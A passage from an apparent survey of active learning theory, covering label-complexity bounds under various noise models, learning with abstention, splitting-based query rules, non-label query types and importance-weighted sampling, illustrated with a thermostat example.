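2. Look for two of them that differ on more than a set share of the inputs, and set aside all the inputs on which they differ.
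3. Repeat with the inputs that are left, until no two of these hypotheses differ on more than that share.

Measuring how often two hypotheses disagree takes only unlabelled inputs. In the office example, the first pair might be "never fine" and "fine throughout the mild band". They disagree on the mild days, so the step sets those days aside. On the remaining days, all the good hypotheses mostly agree, so a few labels are enough to compare them.

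This also suggests why the saving is a factor of about ν. Wherever two hypotheses differ, one of them is wrong, so two hypotheses with errors close to ν can differ on at most about 2ν of the inputs. As long as the inputs on which any of these hypotheses disagree make up a fraction of that order, the learner can restrict the comparisons that need many labels to about a fraction ν of the inputs, and skip the labels that a passive learner would spend on the rest.

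The improvement is modest when people give unreliable answers. If the best hypothesis is wrong on 30% of inputs, the main term falls by a factor of about three. If it is wrong on 1%, the factor is about a hundred, but this term dominates only when ε is well below 1%.

Learning can also require labels beyond the main term. That term vanishes when ν = 0, but a controller learning intervals still needs about 1/ε labels on the worst distributions, as the previous section showed. In noisy problems, these additional labels become a smaller share of the total as ε shrinks. With ν = 0.1 and d = 2, the main term is 200 labels at ε = 0.01, compared with about 100 additional labels. At ε = 0.001, the main term is 20,000, compared with about 1,000 additional labels.

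## When noisy answers still allow large savings

The ν²/ε² lower bound can limit active learning to a constant-factor saving once ε is well below ν. But this bound depends on the noise only through ν, and a learner can do better if it knows something about how the wrong answers arise.

### Three sources of contradiction

Let η(x) be the probability that the occupant calls input x "too warm". The best possible rule gives every input its likelier label. An occupant can contradict every threshold in at least three ways:

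- *Slips*: the occupant has a fixed limit but presses the wrong button on one day in twenty, whatever the temperature. The best possible rule is in H, and η is never near 1/2.
- *Near-ties*: the occupant is sure about hot days and cold days but could say either around 24 degrees. The best possible rule is in H, but η passes through 1/2.
- *A missing rule*: the occupant always gives the same verdict on the same day, but for reasons that no hypothesis in H can express. The best possible rule is outside H, and η is 0 or 1 everywhere.

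If the controller records humidity but considers only temperature thresholds, the errors humidity causes come from a missing rule. If no sensor records humidity, its effect looks like slips or near-ties. A missing rule, slips and near-ties can all give the same ν, but the number of labels needed to get within ε of the best threshold ranges from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε².

### Slips at a bounded rate

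Under *bounded noise*, or Massart noise, the best possible rule is in H and each answer is wrong with probability at most β < 1/2. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case*, showed how to make any active learner for the realizable case tolerate such noise. The learner repeats each question until it is confident which answer is likelier, then continues as if the occupant had given that answer.

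Wald's sequential test, a stopping rule from the 1940s, works well here. It repeats each question until one answer leads the other by k. With β = 0.05 and k = 2, the wrong answer wins about once in 360 questions, and a question takes 2.2 answers on average. Binary search over a thousand days asks ten questions, so it needs about 22 answers and gets all ten questions right 97% of the time. The table gives the average number of answers when k is just large enough for the whole search to succeed with probability 95%.

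| Highest slip rate β | Margin 1 − 2β | Answers, 1,000 days | Answers, 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 22 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 99 | 240 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 2,700 | 6,000 |

A pool a thousand times as large takes only two to three times as many answers, so the savings are still exponential. The number of answers needed also depends on the *noise margin*, 1 − 2β. Cutting the margin from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 25, because the number of tosses needed to detect a coin's bias is inversely proportional to the square of the bias.

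Repeating a question helps only if a fresh answer can correct an earlier one, which *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) calls "non-persistent" noise. Hanneke and Yang instead assume that each input has one label and that a second request returns the same one, so their learner pools answers across inputs. It uses unlabelled data to divide the inputs into cells within which the best rule's output hardly ever changes, and takes the majority answer in each cell. For a threshold over a million days, each cell could be a thousand neighbouring days. Only one cell can contain the limit, and in all the others the majority is almost certainly right. CAL can then run on the majority labels.

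For a class with star number s, the bound under bounded noise is s/(1 − 2β)² labels, times logarithmic factors. Classes with a finite star number therefore keep their exponential savings. Intervals have an infinite star number, so they still have no such savings in the worst case.

A small margin hurts active learners more than passive ones, which need about d/((1 − 2β)ε) labels. If 45% of answers are wrong, misclassifying a day raises the chance of disagreeing with its answer only from 45% to 55%. A threshold can therefore misclassify one day in ten and still have an error rate within 0.01 of the best. For a passive learner, this cancels one of the two factors of 1/(1 − 2β). It helps an active learner much less, because locating the threshold ten times less precisely saves only three or four steps of binary search.

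Kääriäinen doubted that assuming bounded noise is any more realistic than assuming no noise, and active learners do tend to ask about the cases where people are least reliable.

### Answers close to a coin toss

*Tsybakov noise* allows answers arbitrarily close to a coin toss, as long as they are rare. The best possible rule must again be in H, and for some constant c and some α between 0 and 1,

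P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

As α approaches 1, near-ties disappear and the condition approaches bounded noise. As α approaches 0, it restricts them less and less.

Suppose that the chance of the answer "too warm" rises evenly from 0% on the coldest of a thousand days to 100% on the hottest. The share of days on which this chance is within t of 50% is then proportional to t, which makes α = 0.5. The best threshold is in the middle and is wrong on a quarter of all days. If the controller's threshold is off by a share r of the days, its error rises by r², because both answers are almost equally likely on the days it misjudges. If the error may rise by ε = 0.01, the threshold can be off by 100 days.

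At that distance from the middle, the occupant gives the likelier answer 60% of the time, which is 0.1 above chance. Detecting a bias of that size takes on the order of 1/0.1², or 100, labels. An active learner can request only useful labels, while a passive learner gets a useful label from about one random day in ten, so it needs on the order of 1,000 labels.

These figures agree with the general rates. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and d, passive learning takes ε^(α−2) labels, and active learning takes ε^(2α−2) if the star number is finite. Hanneke and colleagues removed the last logarithmic factor from the passive rate in 2026, after it had been an open question for twenty years. For ε = 0.01 the rates are:

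| α | Passive | Active, finite star number | Active, infinite star number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 320 | 10 | 100 |

Active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of ε^(−α) when the star number is finite. At α = 0.5, this factor is 10 for ε = 0.01 and 100 for ε = 0.0001. The savings keep growing as ε shrinks, unlike the factor of 1/ν in the agnostic case, though they are not exponential.

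The last two columns of the table are equal for α up to 0.5. Hanneke and Yang found that in this high-noise range, all classes with the same VC dimension need the same number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. A controller learning "fine between a and b" then needs about as many labels as one that knows in advance that the comfortable range is wide.

This is because searching for a short comfortable range takes about 1/ε labels even when every answer is right. When α is below 0.5, the near-ties alone need more labels than that, so the search no longer accounts for most of the total. Above 0.5, they need fewer labels than the search, and the difference between easy and hard classes returns.

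To reach these rates, Hanneke and Yang's learner has to avoid using up its label requests on near-ties. It pools answers by cell as before, but stops querying a cell if no clear majority emerges within a set number of requests. It lowers this limit as it works through more inputs, so the inputs it adds later have increasingly clear answers. It can ignore the others because a wrong label on a near-tie adds little error.

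Earlier analyses did not guarantee any savings for classes with an infinite star number. Most used only one consequence of Tsybakov's condition, that a hypothesis within ε of the best error can differ from the best rule on at most about ε^α of the inputs. Hanneke and Yang show that if only this consequence is assumed, active learning is no better than passive learning for some classes, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Their own bound also uses the fact that the noise is limited input by input.

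### Two hypotheses and no noise

Both noise conditions require the best possible rule to be in H. Without that, Kääriäinen proved, even perfectly consistent answers can force a learner to request about 1/ε² labels, and H needs only two members. His theorem, as *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (by Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy) states it, concerns two hypotheses that agree on one input and differ on infinitely many. The following example shows how it works:

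1. The controller considers two rules, "always fine" and "always too warm".
2. There are a million recorded days, all equally likely. Before learning starts, someone tosses a coin for each day and writes the result on a list as that day's verdict. The coin lands on "too warm" either 51% or 49% of the time, and the controller doesn't know which.
3. The occupant answers every question from the list.

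One rule has an error of about 0.49 and the other about 0.51. For any target ε below 0.02, the controller has to find out which is better. Asking about the same day twice gives the same answer, and the answer for one day doesn't help predict the answers for neighbouring days. The controller can therefore only ask about many different days, and it needs about 6,800 answers to pick the better rule with 95% confidence. If the coin were ten times closer to fair, it would need about 680,000 answers and a list with enough days to supply them.

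This class has a VC dimension of 1 and a disagreement coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value. If one of the two rules were always right, a single answer would identify it, as it did for the CoinRun agent. Kääriäinen's two hypotheses agree on one input, and he can adjust the best-in-class error by changing that input's probability. Giving it half of the probability, for instance, roughly halves the error.

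The list has to be long, because if the two rules differed on only a hundred days, the controller could ask about all of them. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy generalize this by showing that, under bounded noise, savings are still possible with a missing rule if the star number is finite and no two hypotheses differ on more than some fixed number of inputs. They add that few interesting classes are likely to meet both requirements. Thresholds on a continuous scale fail the second, because any two of them differ on infinitely many temperatures.

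Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning", and that the field should choose a different goal.

### Paying to abstain

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proposed such a goal in 2021. Their learner may *abstain* on some inputs, at a price slightly below the 1/2 that a random guess would cost on average. Its total cost is

P(it predicts and is wrong) + (1/2 − p)·P(it abstains),

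where p is small, for example 0.01. The aim is a cost of at most ν + ε, where ν is still the error of the best hypothesis in H, which can't abstain.

In the example with the list, a controller that abstains every day has a loss of 0.49, which is about as good as the better of its two rules, and it needs no labels.

The same idea works in general because of a simple fact about any two hypotheses f and g. Wherever they differ, exactly one of them is wrong. A learner that follows them where they agree and abstains where they differ therefore pays

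(error(f) + error(g))/2 − p·P(f and g differ).

Suppose f has an error of 20.0%, g has an error of 20.1%, and they differ on 30% of inputs. With p = 0.01, the combination has a loss of 19.75%, which is lower than the error of either f or g. Finding out whether f or g is better would take about 240,000 labels from the inputs on which they differ.

The algorithm works in rounds, each with twice as many unlabelled inputs as the last. It requests labels and removes hypotheses much as A² does, then checks how far apart the survivors are:

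- If some of them still differ on many inputs, although their error rates are close, the algorithm combines two of them as above and stops. The result costs less than the best hypothesis.
- If all of them are close together, their region of disagreement is at most θ times as large as the distance between them. The algorithm goes on to the next round and makes progress as it would under bounded noise.

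Up to constants, the number of labels is at most

(d·θ(ε/p)/p²)·log²(d/(pεδ)),

whatever the distribution and however the wrong answers arise. If θ is bounded, the savings are exponential. If it isn't, the count still grows no faster than about 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for passive learning. For p = 0.01, however, the factor 1/p² is 10,000, and the constants in the proof add several more zeros.

Zhu explains the factor 1/p² with a single input. Without abstention, both labels are acceptable only if η is within about ε/2 of 1/2, so the learner may have to measure η to within about ε. With abstention, "too warm" and abstaining are both acceptable over a range of η slightly wider than p, and "fine" and abstaining are both acceptable over another such range. The learner then only needs to measure η to within about p/2, however small ε is.

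### Making it efficient

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm must track a version space and find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes, which is computationally intractable even for half-spaces. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, Zhu and Nowak (2022) replace both steps with least-squares regression, which is fast for many classes of functions.

Their learner considers functions that predict η(x) instead of a label. It keeps, implicitly, every function whose squared error on the labels so far is not much larger than the smallest, and the predictions of these functions give a lower and an upper bound on η(x) for each new input. With p = 0.05, it would treat three days as follows:

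| Bounds on the chance of "too warm" | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0.58 to 0.71 | predicts "too warm" without asking |
| 0.46 to 0.53 | abstains without asking |
| 0.42 to 0.57 | asks |

The second row matters most. A learner that queries whenever it can't determine whether η is above or below 1/2 would keep querying such days. Zhu and Nowak prove that, for any sufficiently large budget of B labels, there is a problem on which every learner of this kind has an excess error of at least about 1/B, while their learner reaches the target ε. Zhu's dissertation extends the method to neural networks.

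They also replace θ with a related coefficient that is at most d for linear functions under every distribution, whereas the ordinary θ of half-spaces is bounded only under favourable distributions. But their main theorem assumes that one of the functions gives the true probabilities, so it covers near-ties but not cases where the correct rule is missing from the candidates. They also describe an extension that relaxes this assumption.

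### What the cheaper target leaves out

The new target doesn't get around the old lower bounds. Suppose that the learner eventually has to decide every case and tosses a fair coin wherever it abstained. Its error is then at most

ν + ε + p·P(it abstains).

With p = 0.01, this can exceed ν by one percentage point even if ε is one in a million. The learner has used the usual number of labels for an ordinary accuracy of p, on the order of 1/p². It has also identified which inputs account for the shortfall, which is useful if a human can take over on those inputs.

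The savings hold in the ordinary sense if the noise is bounded. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that when H contains the best possible rule and p is at most a quarter of the noise margin, their learner abstains on at most a fraction 4ε/(1 − 2β) of the inputs. If answers are wrong up to 25% of the time and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.8%.

The savings also depend on comparing the learner, which may abstain, with hypotheses that must always predict. Zhu and Nowak point out that if the learner had to match the best rule that may also abstain, it would again need on the order of 1/ε² labels. It would have to distinguish an η just below 1/2 − p, where predicting is better, from one just above it, where abstaining is better.

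The cost is also the same whether the occupant is undecided or H lacks a rule that predicts the answer. If the occupant is undecided, no rule can predict the answer much better than a coin flip, so abstaining loses almost nothing. In the example with the list, the occupant has a definite verdict on every day, yet the controller meets its target by abstaining on all of them. A richer hypothesis class might predict such verdicts if they followed some pattern. To tell the two cases apart, the controller can ask again about days on which it abstained. If the answers vary, the occupant is undecided. If they stay the same, and the occupant isn't repeating a remembered answer, something about those days determines the verdict and no hypothesis in H takes it into account.

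## Asking more selectively, or asking other kinds of question

CAL and its noise-tolerant versions request a label wherever the surviving hypotheses disagree, even when the answer could make little difference. A learner can often use fewer labels by choosing among those inputs. When no choice of inputs helps, it may still be able to ask the human a different kind of question.

### Splitting the candidates evenly

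*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) describes a small class on which CAL can waste nearly all of its questions. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is always right, and 1,034 inputs. Each of the first 1,024 inputs is positive under just one hypothesis, a different one for each input. A hypothesis's labels on the last ten inputs give its number in binary, one digit per input.

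Ten questions about the last ten inputs identify the right hypothesis, because each answer halves the number of remaining candidates. A question about any other input usually gets the answer "negative", which eliminates only one candidate. CAL takes the inputs in random order and, because the hypotheses disagree on every input, it asks an average of about 160 questions. With 2²⁰ (about a million) hypotheses, it asks about 91,000 questions when 20 would be enough.

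*Generalized binary search* avoids this by always querying the input that divides the surviving hypotheses most evenly. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gave the first general guarantee for it. If all N hypotheses are equally likely, the rule needs on average at most 4·ln(N) times as many labels as the best possible strategy. For 1,024 hypotheses, this bound is about 28 times as many.

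The guarantee is relative to other strategies, so the rule still needs many labels when every strategy does. It also applies to the average number of labels over hypotheses, which can be much lower than the worst case. For m points on a circle, some half-planes take m labels to identify, but one picked at random from all the distinguishable half-planes takes only about log(m) on average.

Generalized binary search can ask far more questions than necessary because it ignores how one question affects the usefulness of the next. This matters most when some hypotheses are far likelier than others and the learner tries to halve their total probability instead of their number. Dasgupta constructs a class of 1,001 hypotheses for which the best strategy averages fewer than three questions, while generalized binary search averages at least 250.

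For half-spaces, an even split means cutting a many-dimensional body into two parts of equal volume, and calculating such volumes exactly is intractable. In *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces*, Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) estimate them by random sampling. If a gap of width γ separates the positive inputs in the pool from the negative ones, their algorithm needs at most on the order of d·log(1/γ) times as many labels as the best strategy. They also construct a pool on which CAL needs exponentially more labels than the greedy rule.

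CAL is sometimes as good as any rule, though. Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, consider n points with d measurements each, divided into k classes that each fill a box. If the boxes may overlap, CAL needs on the order of kd·log(n/(kd)) labels, and on the worst sets of points no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the boxes can't overlap and k is small, a more selective rule needs fewer labels than CAL by a factor of about log(d). This is because a cut along one measurement separates each pair of non-overlapping boxes, so the rule can look for about k² cuts, while CAL has to locate all 2kd faces.

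### The splitting index

Counting hypotheses is a poor measure of progress when many of them are nearly identical, and it doesn't work at all for an infinite class. The splitting index, which an earlier section introduced, counts pairs of hypotheses instead. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, defines it in two steps:

- An input *ρ-splits* a set of pairs if either answer would eliminate at least a fraction ρ of them.
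- A set of hypotheses is *(ρ, ε, τ)-splittable* if, for every finite set of its pairs that differ on more than a share ε of inputs, a random input ρ-splits the pairs with probability at least τ.

The number of labels depends mainly on ρ, and the number of unlabelled inputs on τ. If a set of hypotheses is not splittable in this sense, every learner needs at least 1/ρ labels or at least 1/τ unlabelled inputs to learn some of the hypotheses in it. If the hypotheses near h* are splittable at every distance down to ε/2, about d/ρ labels are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Diameter-Based Active Learning* (2017) gives these factors as log²(1/ε) and some smaller ones.

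The class with the binary digits illustrates ρ and τ. Any two hypotheses differ in at least one of the ten digits, so for any set of pairs, one of the digits separates at least a tenth of them, which makes ρ at least 1/10. That digit is one input in 1,034, so τ is about 0.001, and the learner needs a pool of a thousand or more inputs to be likely to find it. At the start there are 523,776 pairs. A question about a digit eliminates 75% of them whatever the answer, while the answer "negative" on one of the other inputs eliminates 0.2%.

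When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the hypotheses are half-spaces through its centre, the splitting index ρ is 1/8 in every dimension d, whereas the disagreement coefficient θ grows like √d. The splitting index can therefore give a lower label count than θ when the input distribution is favourable. According to Hanneke and Yang, it gives the best possible count for each fixed distribution, up to a logarithmic factor that depends on τ. Hanneke's monograph described removing this factor as an important open problem.

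Dasgupta calls his algorithm "hopelessly intractable" and offers it only to prove the bound. It also assumes that every answer is correct, as do CAL and generalized binary search.

### Skipping inputs with little dissent

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, found a selective rule that tolerates wrong answers. Their learner skips an input if few of the surviving hypotheses depart from the rest there, provided that this never ignores any one hypothesis too often. It works in rounds, and each round halves the target error:

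1. For each unlabelled input, choose a probability of predicting "positive", of predicting "negative" and of abstaining.
2. Require that the predictions contradict each surviving hypothesis on at most a small share of inputs, set at 1/64 of the round's target error.
3. Among all choices that meet this requirement, take the one that abstains least. This is a linear program.
4. Draw inputs at random in proportion to their probability of abstention, request their labels, and remove the hypotheses that do clearly worse than the best.

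If the predictions could never contradict a surviving hypothesis, the learner would have to abstain on the whole region of disagreement, and the rule would be much like CAL. Allowing a few contradictions can considerably shrink the set of inputs it asks about.

When the hypotheses are half-spaces through the centre of a sphere in 100 dimensions, and every surviving hypothesis has a boundary within a small angle of the true one, the survivors disagree only in a band along the true boundary. This band holds about 25 times as many inputs as the most tilted survivor mislabels. But an input near the edge of the band is mislabelled only by survivors that tilt in almost exactly its direction. The learner can therefore ask only about inputs in the inner fifth of the band and use the survivors' majority label in the outer four fifths. These majority labels contradict each survivor on at most about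 2% of the inputs that survivor mislabels.

In the label bound, σ replaces θ. It is the largest value, over all rounds, of the share of inputs on which the learner abstains divided by the distance of the survivors from h*. σ is never larger than θ. The table leaves out constants, the δ term and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Disagreement-based rule | Confidence-rated rule |
|---|---|---|
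| Any class, no noise | θ·log(1/ε)·d log θ | σ·log(1/ε)·d log σ |
| Any class, best-in-class error ν | θ·d·(ν²/ε² + log²(1/ε)) | σ·d·(ν²/ε² + log²(1/ε)) |
| Half-spaces through the centre, no noise | d^(3/2)·log²(1/ε) | d·log(1/ε) |

The last row holds for all log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, once the inputs are centred and scaled. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the confidence-rated bound is lower by a factor of about 46.

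The rule cannot help the controller whose occupant is never comfortable. Every short range is still possible, and agreeing with "never fine" on most days would completely contradict some of them, so the learner has to abstain on nearly every day. The proof also assumes a very large amount of unlabelled data. For ε = 0.01, the last round alone uses about 300 billion inputs per unit of VC dimension.

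Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*, choose the sampling probabilities directly. Let λᵢ be the probability of querying input i from a pool of n, and Δ(h) the amount by which the error of h exceeds that of h*. To tell h from h*, the learner needs a number of labels of order

(the sum of 1/(λᵢn²) over the inputs where h and h* differ) / max(Δ(h), ε)².

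The best probabilities minimize the largest of these numbers over all h. Because Δ(h) is unknown, the learner re-estimates the errors and recalculates the probabilities in stages. The resulting label count is never worse than the disagreement-based bounds, apart from logarithmic factors. On one specially constructed pool, θ is at least of order √n, while the best sampling probabilities need only about log(n) labels. Any rule that samples evenly from the region of disagreement does badly on that pool.

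### Competing with the best strategy

These rules improve on CAL, but none of the guarantees for noisy answers compares them with the best strategy for the problem at hand. Price and Zhou's algorithm has such a guarantee when ε is at least a constant multiple of ν. It needs at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best strategy for the same class and input distribution, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. (The comparison allows the best strategy slightly different values of ν and ε.)

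The argument is simplest without noise. Suppose every hypothesis has a weight, and for each input x let r(x) be the share of the weight on the less popular label. Suppose also that some strategy finds the right hypothesis in m questions. If every answer were the more popular one, m answers would eliminate at most m times the largest r(x) of the weight. If that were only a few percent, many hypotheses would still fit, and the strategy could not have succeeded. So some input must have an r(x) of at least about 1/(10m), unless a single hypothesis already holds most of the weight. Asking about that input eliminates at least this share of the weight whatever the answer, and repeating this about m·log|H| times leaves one hypothesis.

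To handle noise, the learner must multiply a hypothesis's weight by about 0.82 when an answer contradicts it, instead of removing the hypothesis. It must also draw each question at random from many inputs with a large r(x), because the wrong answers might all fall on the single most informative input.

The third change addresses the fact that most of the weight can settle on a cluster of similar hypotheses that are all wrong. The popular label then has nearly all the weight almost everywhere, so no question looks informative. When this happens, Price and Zhou choose questions as if the cluster had half its weight, so that the learner keeps testing it against the other hypotheses.

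They also prove that no efficient algorithm can avoid an overhead of this size. The proof starts from *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection so that together they contain every item. To confirm a rule such as "never fine", a learner needs a set of inputs that includes, for each rival rule, at least one on which the two differ. Choosing the fewest such inputs is a set-cover problem. Approximating set cover to within a small enough multiple of the logarithm of the number of items is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. For some constant c, finding a strategy within a factor c·log|H| of the best is therefore NP-hard too, even when all answers are correct. A better strategy may well exist for a given class, but no fast method can find one for every class.

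The algorithm assumes that the learner knows the input distribution and can query any input from it. Its running time grows with the number of hypotheses, so it suits a list of a thousand candidates better than a class like half-spaces in many dimensions. The guarantee does not apply when ε is much smaller than ν.

### Questions that are not about a single label

No choice of inputs helps when each label can eliminate only one of many hypotheses. If the learner could ask any yes-or-no question, it could number its hypotheses in binary and ask for each digit of the correct one's number, which takes log₂|H| questions. But an occupant couldn't answer questions about the digits of the number assigned to their comfort rule. Useful questions reveal more than a label does and are still ones a person can answer.

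Four kinds of question have exact results. In the table, n is the number of inputs to label, and the last column leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Question | What the human must be able to do | Where it helps | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: "Find a case that all the remaining rules get wrong" | Look through a large collection, and know when there is nothing to find | Intervals | log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε |
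| Comparison: "Which of these two is closer to the limit?" | Rank inputs consistently on one scale | Half-planes, and half-spaces under extra conditions | log(n) instead of n |
| Region: "Is every case in this region too warm?" | Check a claim about many inputs at once | Any class of finite VC dimension d | d·log(n) instead of up to n |
| Synthesized: "What about this case, which I made up?" | Judge an input that may never occur | Half-spaces, but not intervals | d·log(n) instead of n |

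### Asking for an example

In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016), the learner can ask for an input that every surviving hypothesis gets wrong. The human either supplies one with its label or reports that there is none. If the controller starts with only the rule "never fine", the occupant can answer the first search with any comfortable temperature, and the two binary searches described earlier then find the ends of the comfortable range.

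The example must refute all the surviving hypotheses because a counterexample to a single interval could lie just beyond its edge and reveal almost nothing about other days.

Their algorithm works through a series of growing classes, such as "never fine", then one comfortable range, then two. When a counterexample shows that the current class is too simple, the learner moves to the smallest class that fits all the answers so far and runs CAL there. By the time it reaches k ranges, it has found a comfortable day in each and an uncomfortable day between neighbouring ones, which keeps θ at 4k or less. If the true rule has k ranges, the learner makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, which is at most 13 for three ranges and an error of 0.1%. The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

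Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of a filter for hate speech. A random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but a web search quickly finds some. They assume that the human labels a counterexample as the best hypothesis would, which is plausible because people who choose their own example tend to choose a clear one.

I would expect more trouble from the answer "there is none".

The learner stops looking after this answer, so if an occupant overlooks a rare comfortable temperature, the controller is left with "never fine". The human now has to do, by searching, the checking that used to take 1/ε labels.

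### Comparisons and regions

In *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017), the learner can also ask which of two inputs lies closer to the boundary. For half-planes, each round goes as follows:

1. Request the labels of 30 random points.
2. Use comparisons to find the positive point closest to the boundary.
3. Draw the smallest convex shape around the positive points. Its two edges at the closest point both lead away from the boundary, so every point in the wedge between those two directions must be positive.
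4. Do the same for the negative points, then repeat with the points that are still undecided.

Each round takes at most 60 questions and, with probability at least 1/2, determines the labels of half the remaining points. The total number of questions therefore grows with log(n), even for the points on a circle, where no learner that can ask only for labels achieves this.

These savings are not guaranteed in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues arrange n points so that all the rival half-spaces rank them in the same order. Comparisons then cannot distinguish the half-spaces, and the learner again needs on the order of n questions. The savings return if the inputs' coordinates have few digits or if the gap between the two classes is wide enough.

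They also show that the number of questions needed depends, in general, on the *inference dimension*, the smallest k such that, among any k inputs, the answers about the others always determine the label of at least one. If k is finite, about k·log(k)·log(n) questions are enough. If it is infinite, some distributions require about 1/ε. If the learner can ask only for labels, the inference dimension reduces to the star number.

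Comparisons could also help the controller with intervals if discomfort grows steadily with distance from the comfortable range. The occupant would find the warmer of two neighbouring cold days more bearable, so each comparison would show whether the range is warmer or colder than those days. About ten comparisons would find the most comfortable of a thousand days. The occupant would have to consistently rank even the days they dislike.

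A *region query* asks whether all inputs in some region have a given label. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) again uses half-planes as its first example. Two lines can always divide the points into four groups of roughly equal size. The unknown boundary is a straight line, so it misses at least one of the four regions, and all the points in that region share a label. Asking whether each region is all positive or all negative takes at most eight questions and settles about a quarter of the points. Repeating this on the remaining points labels a thousand points with at most about 200 questions.

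For intervals, the saving is larger still. If the occupant is never comfortable, the single question "Is every day uncomfortable?" replaces a thousand labels.

Kontonis and colleagues prove that about d·log(n) region queries are enough for any class of VC dimension d. In general, the regions must be about as complicated as the hypotheses, because for some classes, using much simpler regions makes the number of queries grow like a power of n. Simpler regions are enough for some familiar classes, such as unions of several intervals, where each region can be a single interval that a person can easily understand. However, the theorem assumes that the person never misses an exception, and they may not be able to check every case in a region.

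### Inputs that the learner makes up

Synthesized queries bring exponential savings for half-planes but not for intervals. Wang and Dughmi's proof uses the fact that if three invented points are positive, every real point in the triangle they form is positive too. The learner can determine the labels of a constant fraction of the real points by placing a fixed number of invented points around the centre of the data. In d dimensions, the best known method needs on the order of d·log²(d)·log(n) questions. Black and colleagues, in their work on half-spaces, credit this result to Hopkins and others.

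It isn't yet clear which other classes benefit. The star number determines this for real inputs, but Wang and Dughmi show that its natural counterpart for invented inputs does not. In one class, two invented inputs are enough to confirm any labelling, but the number of questions needed to find the right labelling grows as a power of 1/ε.

In September 2026 they proposed a different test. They conjectured that if a learner can label any m inputs with on the order of log(m) questions, then some fixed number of questions can always halve the labellings still possible, however large m is. They proved this for nearly perfect learners. If log₂(m) + B questions are always enough to label m inputs, then 2^(B+2) − 1 questions are always enough to halve the possible labellings, which is seven questions when B = 1.

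The conjecture covers infinite classes, and its counterpart for finite classes is false. Suppose 10,240 hypotheses fall into ten groups of 1,024. The learner can find the right group with ten questions and the right member with ten more. But each of the first ten questions can rule out only one group, so it takes at least five to eliminate half of the hypotheses, and this number grows with the number of groups. An infinite class with the same property would show that fast learning doesn't require steady halving. As of early December 2026, the conjecture still appears to be open.

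## Running the rule when hypotheses cannot be listed

CAL, A² and the more selective rules all require tracking which hypotheses are still possible. A computer can check each of a thousand candidates, but a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers has far too many possible settings to check one by one. Nobody knows an efficient way to describe all the settings that fit a given set of labels, either.

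Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, point out two more drawbacks of version spaces. A single computational error can permanently exclude the best hypothesis. Also, labels collected to narrow down one hypothesis class are a biased sample for any other class, so a later project can't freely reuse them.

Their own method keeps no version space. It needs only an ordinary training routine that searches for the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled inputs, and it chooses its questions partly at random.

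### Random questions and weighted answers

The method builds on the proposal in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* to ask about each input with a certain probability and weight the answers accordingly. When the k-th input x arrives, the learner does the following:

1. Fit the hypothesis h that has the smallest weighted error on the labels so far.
2. Fit a rival h′, the best hypothesis among those that give x the other label.
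3. Let G be the amount by which the rival's weighted error exceeds that of h. If G is at most about √(C·log(k)/k), set the query probability q to 1. Otherwise set q to roughly (1/G² + 1/G)·C·log(k)/k. Here C grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.
4. Request the label with probability q. If the label arrives, store it with weight 1/q.

A large G means labelling x the other way would contradict many earlier answers, so q is small, though never zero. When the inputs run out, the learner returns the hypothesis with the smallest weighted error.

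The weights keep the error estimate unbiased. Let e be 1 if a hypothesis mislabels x and 0 if it doesn't. The input adds e/q to the weighted count of mistakes with probability q, and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds

q·(e/q) + (1 − q)·0 = e.

This is what it would have added if the learner had requested every label.

Suppose the controller asks about all 200 days near the limit and about each of the other 800 days with probability 0.1, which gives it about 280 labels. One threshold contradicts 40 of the labels near the limit and one of the others. The unweighted estimate of its error is 41/280, or about 15%. Weighting counts the one contradiction far from the limit as ten, which lowers the estimate to 50/1,000, or 5%.

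The calculation works for any hypothesis, including one outside the learner's own class, so others can reuse the labels. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because each input's selection probability is known. The estimate can still be unreliable if a model makes most of its mistakes where q was small, because it then depends on a few heavily weighted labels.

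The method also recovers from wrong answers, because it fits h from the whole class each time. A wrong answer about day 428 would count against the true threshold, but later answers could outweigh it.

After n inputs, the learner has roughly the same error guarantee as a passive learner with n labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the learner requests on the order of θ·(νn + √(n·log n)) labels, ignoring C and smaller terms. Even without noise, this bound grows like √n. For a million inputs, √n is 1,000, whereas CAL needed about 27 labels for a million days.

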